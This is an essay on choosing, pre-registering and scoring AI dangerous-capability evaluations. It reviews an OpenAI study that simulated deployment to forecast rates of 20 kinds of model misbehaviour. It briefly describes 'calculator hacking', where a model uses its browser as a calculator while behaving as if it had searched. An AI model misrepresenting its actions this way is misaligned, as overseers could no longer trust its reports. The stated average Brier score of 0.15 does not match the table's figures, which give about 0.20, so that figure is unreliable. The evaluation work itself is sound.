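The formal model can't be used to choose between a cyber range and a persuasion test, because it puts all dangers on one scale. It also assumes that tests never raise false alarms. The model is more useful for deciding how to spread tests of different difficulty within one field.

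### Recording the choice before training ends

For one of their scenarios, Bova and colleagues recommend registering new tests in advance, along with the results evaluators would expect if their current estimates were right and if those estimates were too low. A team choosing what to build could likewise record, before training ends, each candidate's chance of arrival, detection rate, harm avoided, cost and build time, and the date by which it needs the result.

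The record should include the tests the team rejected and why. Otherwise a later reviewer can't tell whether the team overlooked a capability, thought it unlikely or lacked the staff to test for it. Measure 7.3 of the EU's safety chapter requires developers to report the relevant results of evaluations they ran and how they scored them, but it doesn't require them to list the tests they rejected. Such a list could show criminals which capabilities a developer isn't testing for, so the developer could give it to the AI Office or an independent evaluator and publish only the totals.

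The team also has to define what would count as a capability having arrived. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions about AI that its author had made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast of METR's time horizon already looked clearly too conservative. Another prediction, that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, also seemed to have failed, but the outcome was more ambiguous on closer inspection. A claim such as "the model can help novices in a laboratory" would be at least as hard to settle without an agreed procedure and success rate.

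### Scoring misses, unused tests and late tests

Suppose the hypothetical team built the cyber range and the laboratory trial, and the next model has dangerous abilities in hacking and AI research, but not in the other two areas listed.

| Capability | Forecast | Arrived? | Test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 70% | Yes | Ready on time | Detected |
| Laboratory help | 30% | No | Ready on time | Unused test |
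| AI research | 60% | Yes | Rejected | Miss |
| Persuasion | 50% | No | Rejected | No test needed |

The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.15, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but the team still missed one of the two dangerous abilities. With hindsight, the cyber range and the AI research test would have avoided an expected 62 units of harm, compared with 32 for the set the team built. The team followed its own figures correctly, so a reviewer should look at the harm estimates and the size of the budget before blaming the forecasters.

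If the cyber range was ready only after the developer gave the model access to its systems, the team should record it as late, even if it worked perfectly. The team should also record the length of the delay, because a two-week delay needs a different remedy from a six-month one. If the range was ready on time but failed to detect the ability, the team should attribute the failure to the test rather than to the choice of which ability to evaluate.

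An unused test shouldn't count against a team by itself. A team that used every test it built would probably be preparing for too little. CDC, for example, prepares many more vaccine viruses than anyone needs. A fair way to score the team's choices is to compare them with the simplest alternative, such as rerunning last year's tests and building nothing new. If, over several rounds, the new set detects no more than the old tests would have, the team's method of choosing isn't helping.

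The hardest entries to fill in are those for tests that nobody built, because the team may not know that a model has gained the ability, and a miss can look like a correct rejection. The team should record "not tested" separately from "tested and absent". It can also save a copy of each model and run the missing test if someone builds it later. Outside evaluators and incident reports may reveal some of the other misses. The harm avoided is even harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the safeguards.

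### A pattern from OpenAI

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this kind of scoring. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used those rates as forecasts. After release, they applied the same measurements to real conversations and checked whether they had missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate had moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

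Across several releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

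OpenAI's researchers handled changes to their study in a way worth copying. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. After the release, they improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore made blind, but after release. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the comparison forecasts. Correcting them made the researchers' own method look worse, and they published the results from all three stages.

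Evaluators could adopt the fixed categories, the registered scoring rule, the no-change comparison and the public corrections. They would also have to list the tests they rejected, since OpenAI's researchers measured every category and didn't have to choose which tests to build. The study also measured how often models misbehave in ordinary chats, not what a model could do for a determined attacker. As the researchers acknowledge, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

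OpenAI's researchers could also score their forecasts within weeks, using hundreds of thousands of conversations. A team that chooses tests twice a year, from five candidates each time, gets only ten outcomes a year. Even if each of the ten capabilities had exactly the 30% chance the team gave it, anywhere from one to five could easily appear. Developers would learn much sooner whether their forecasts are accurate if they used the same definitions and pooled their records.
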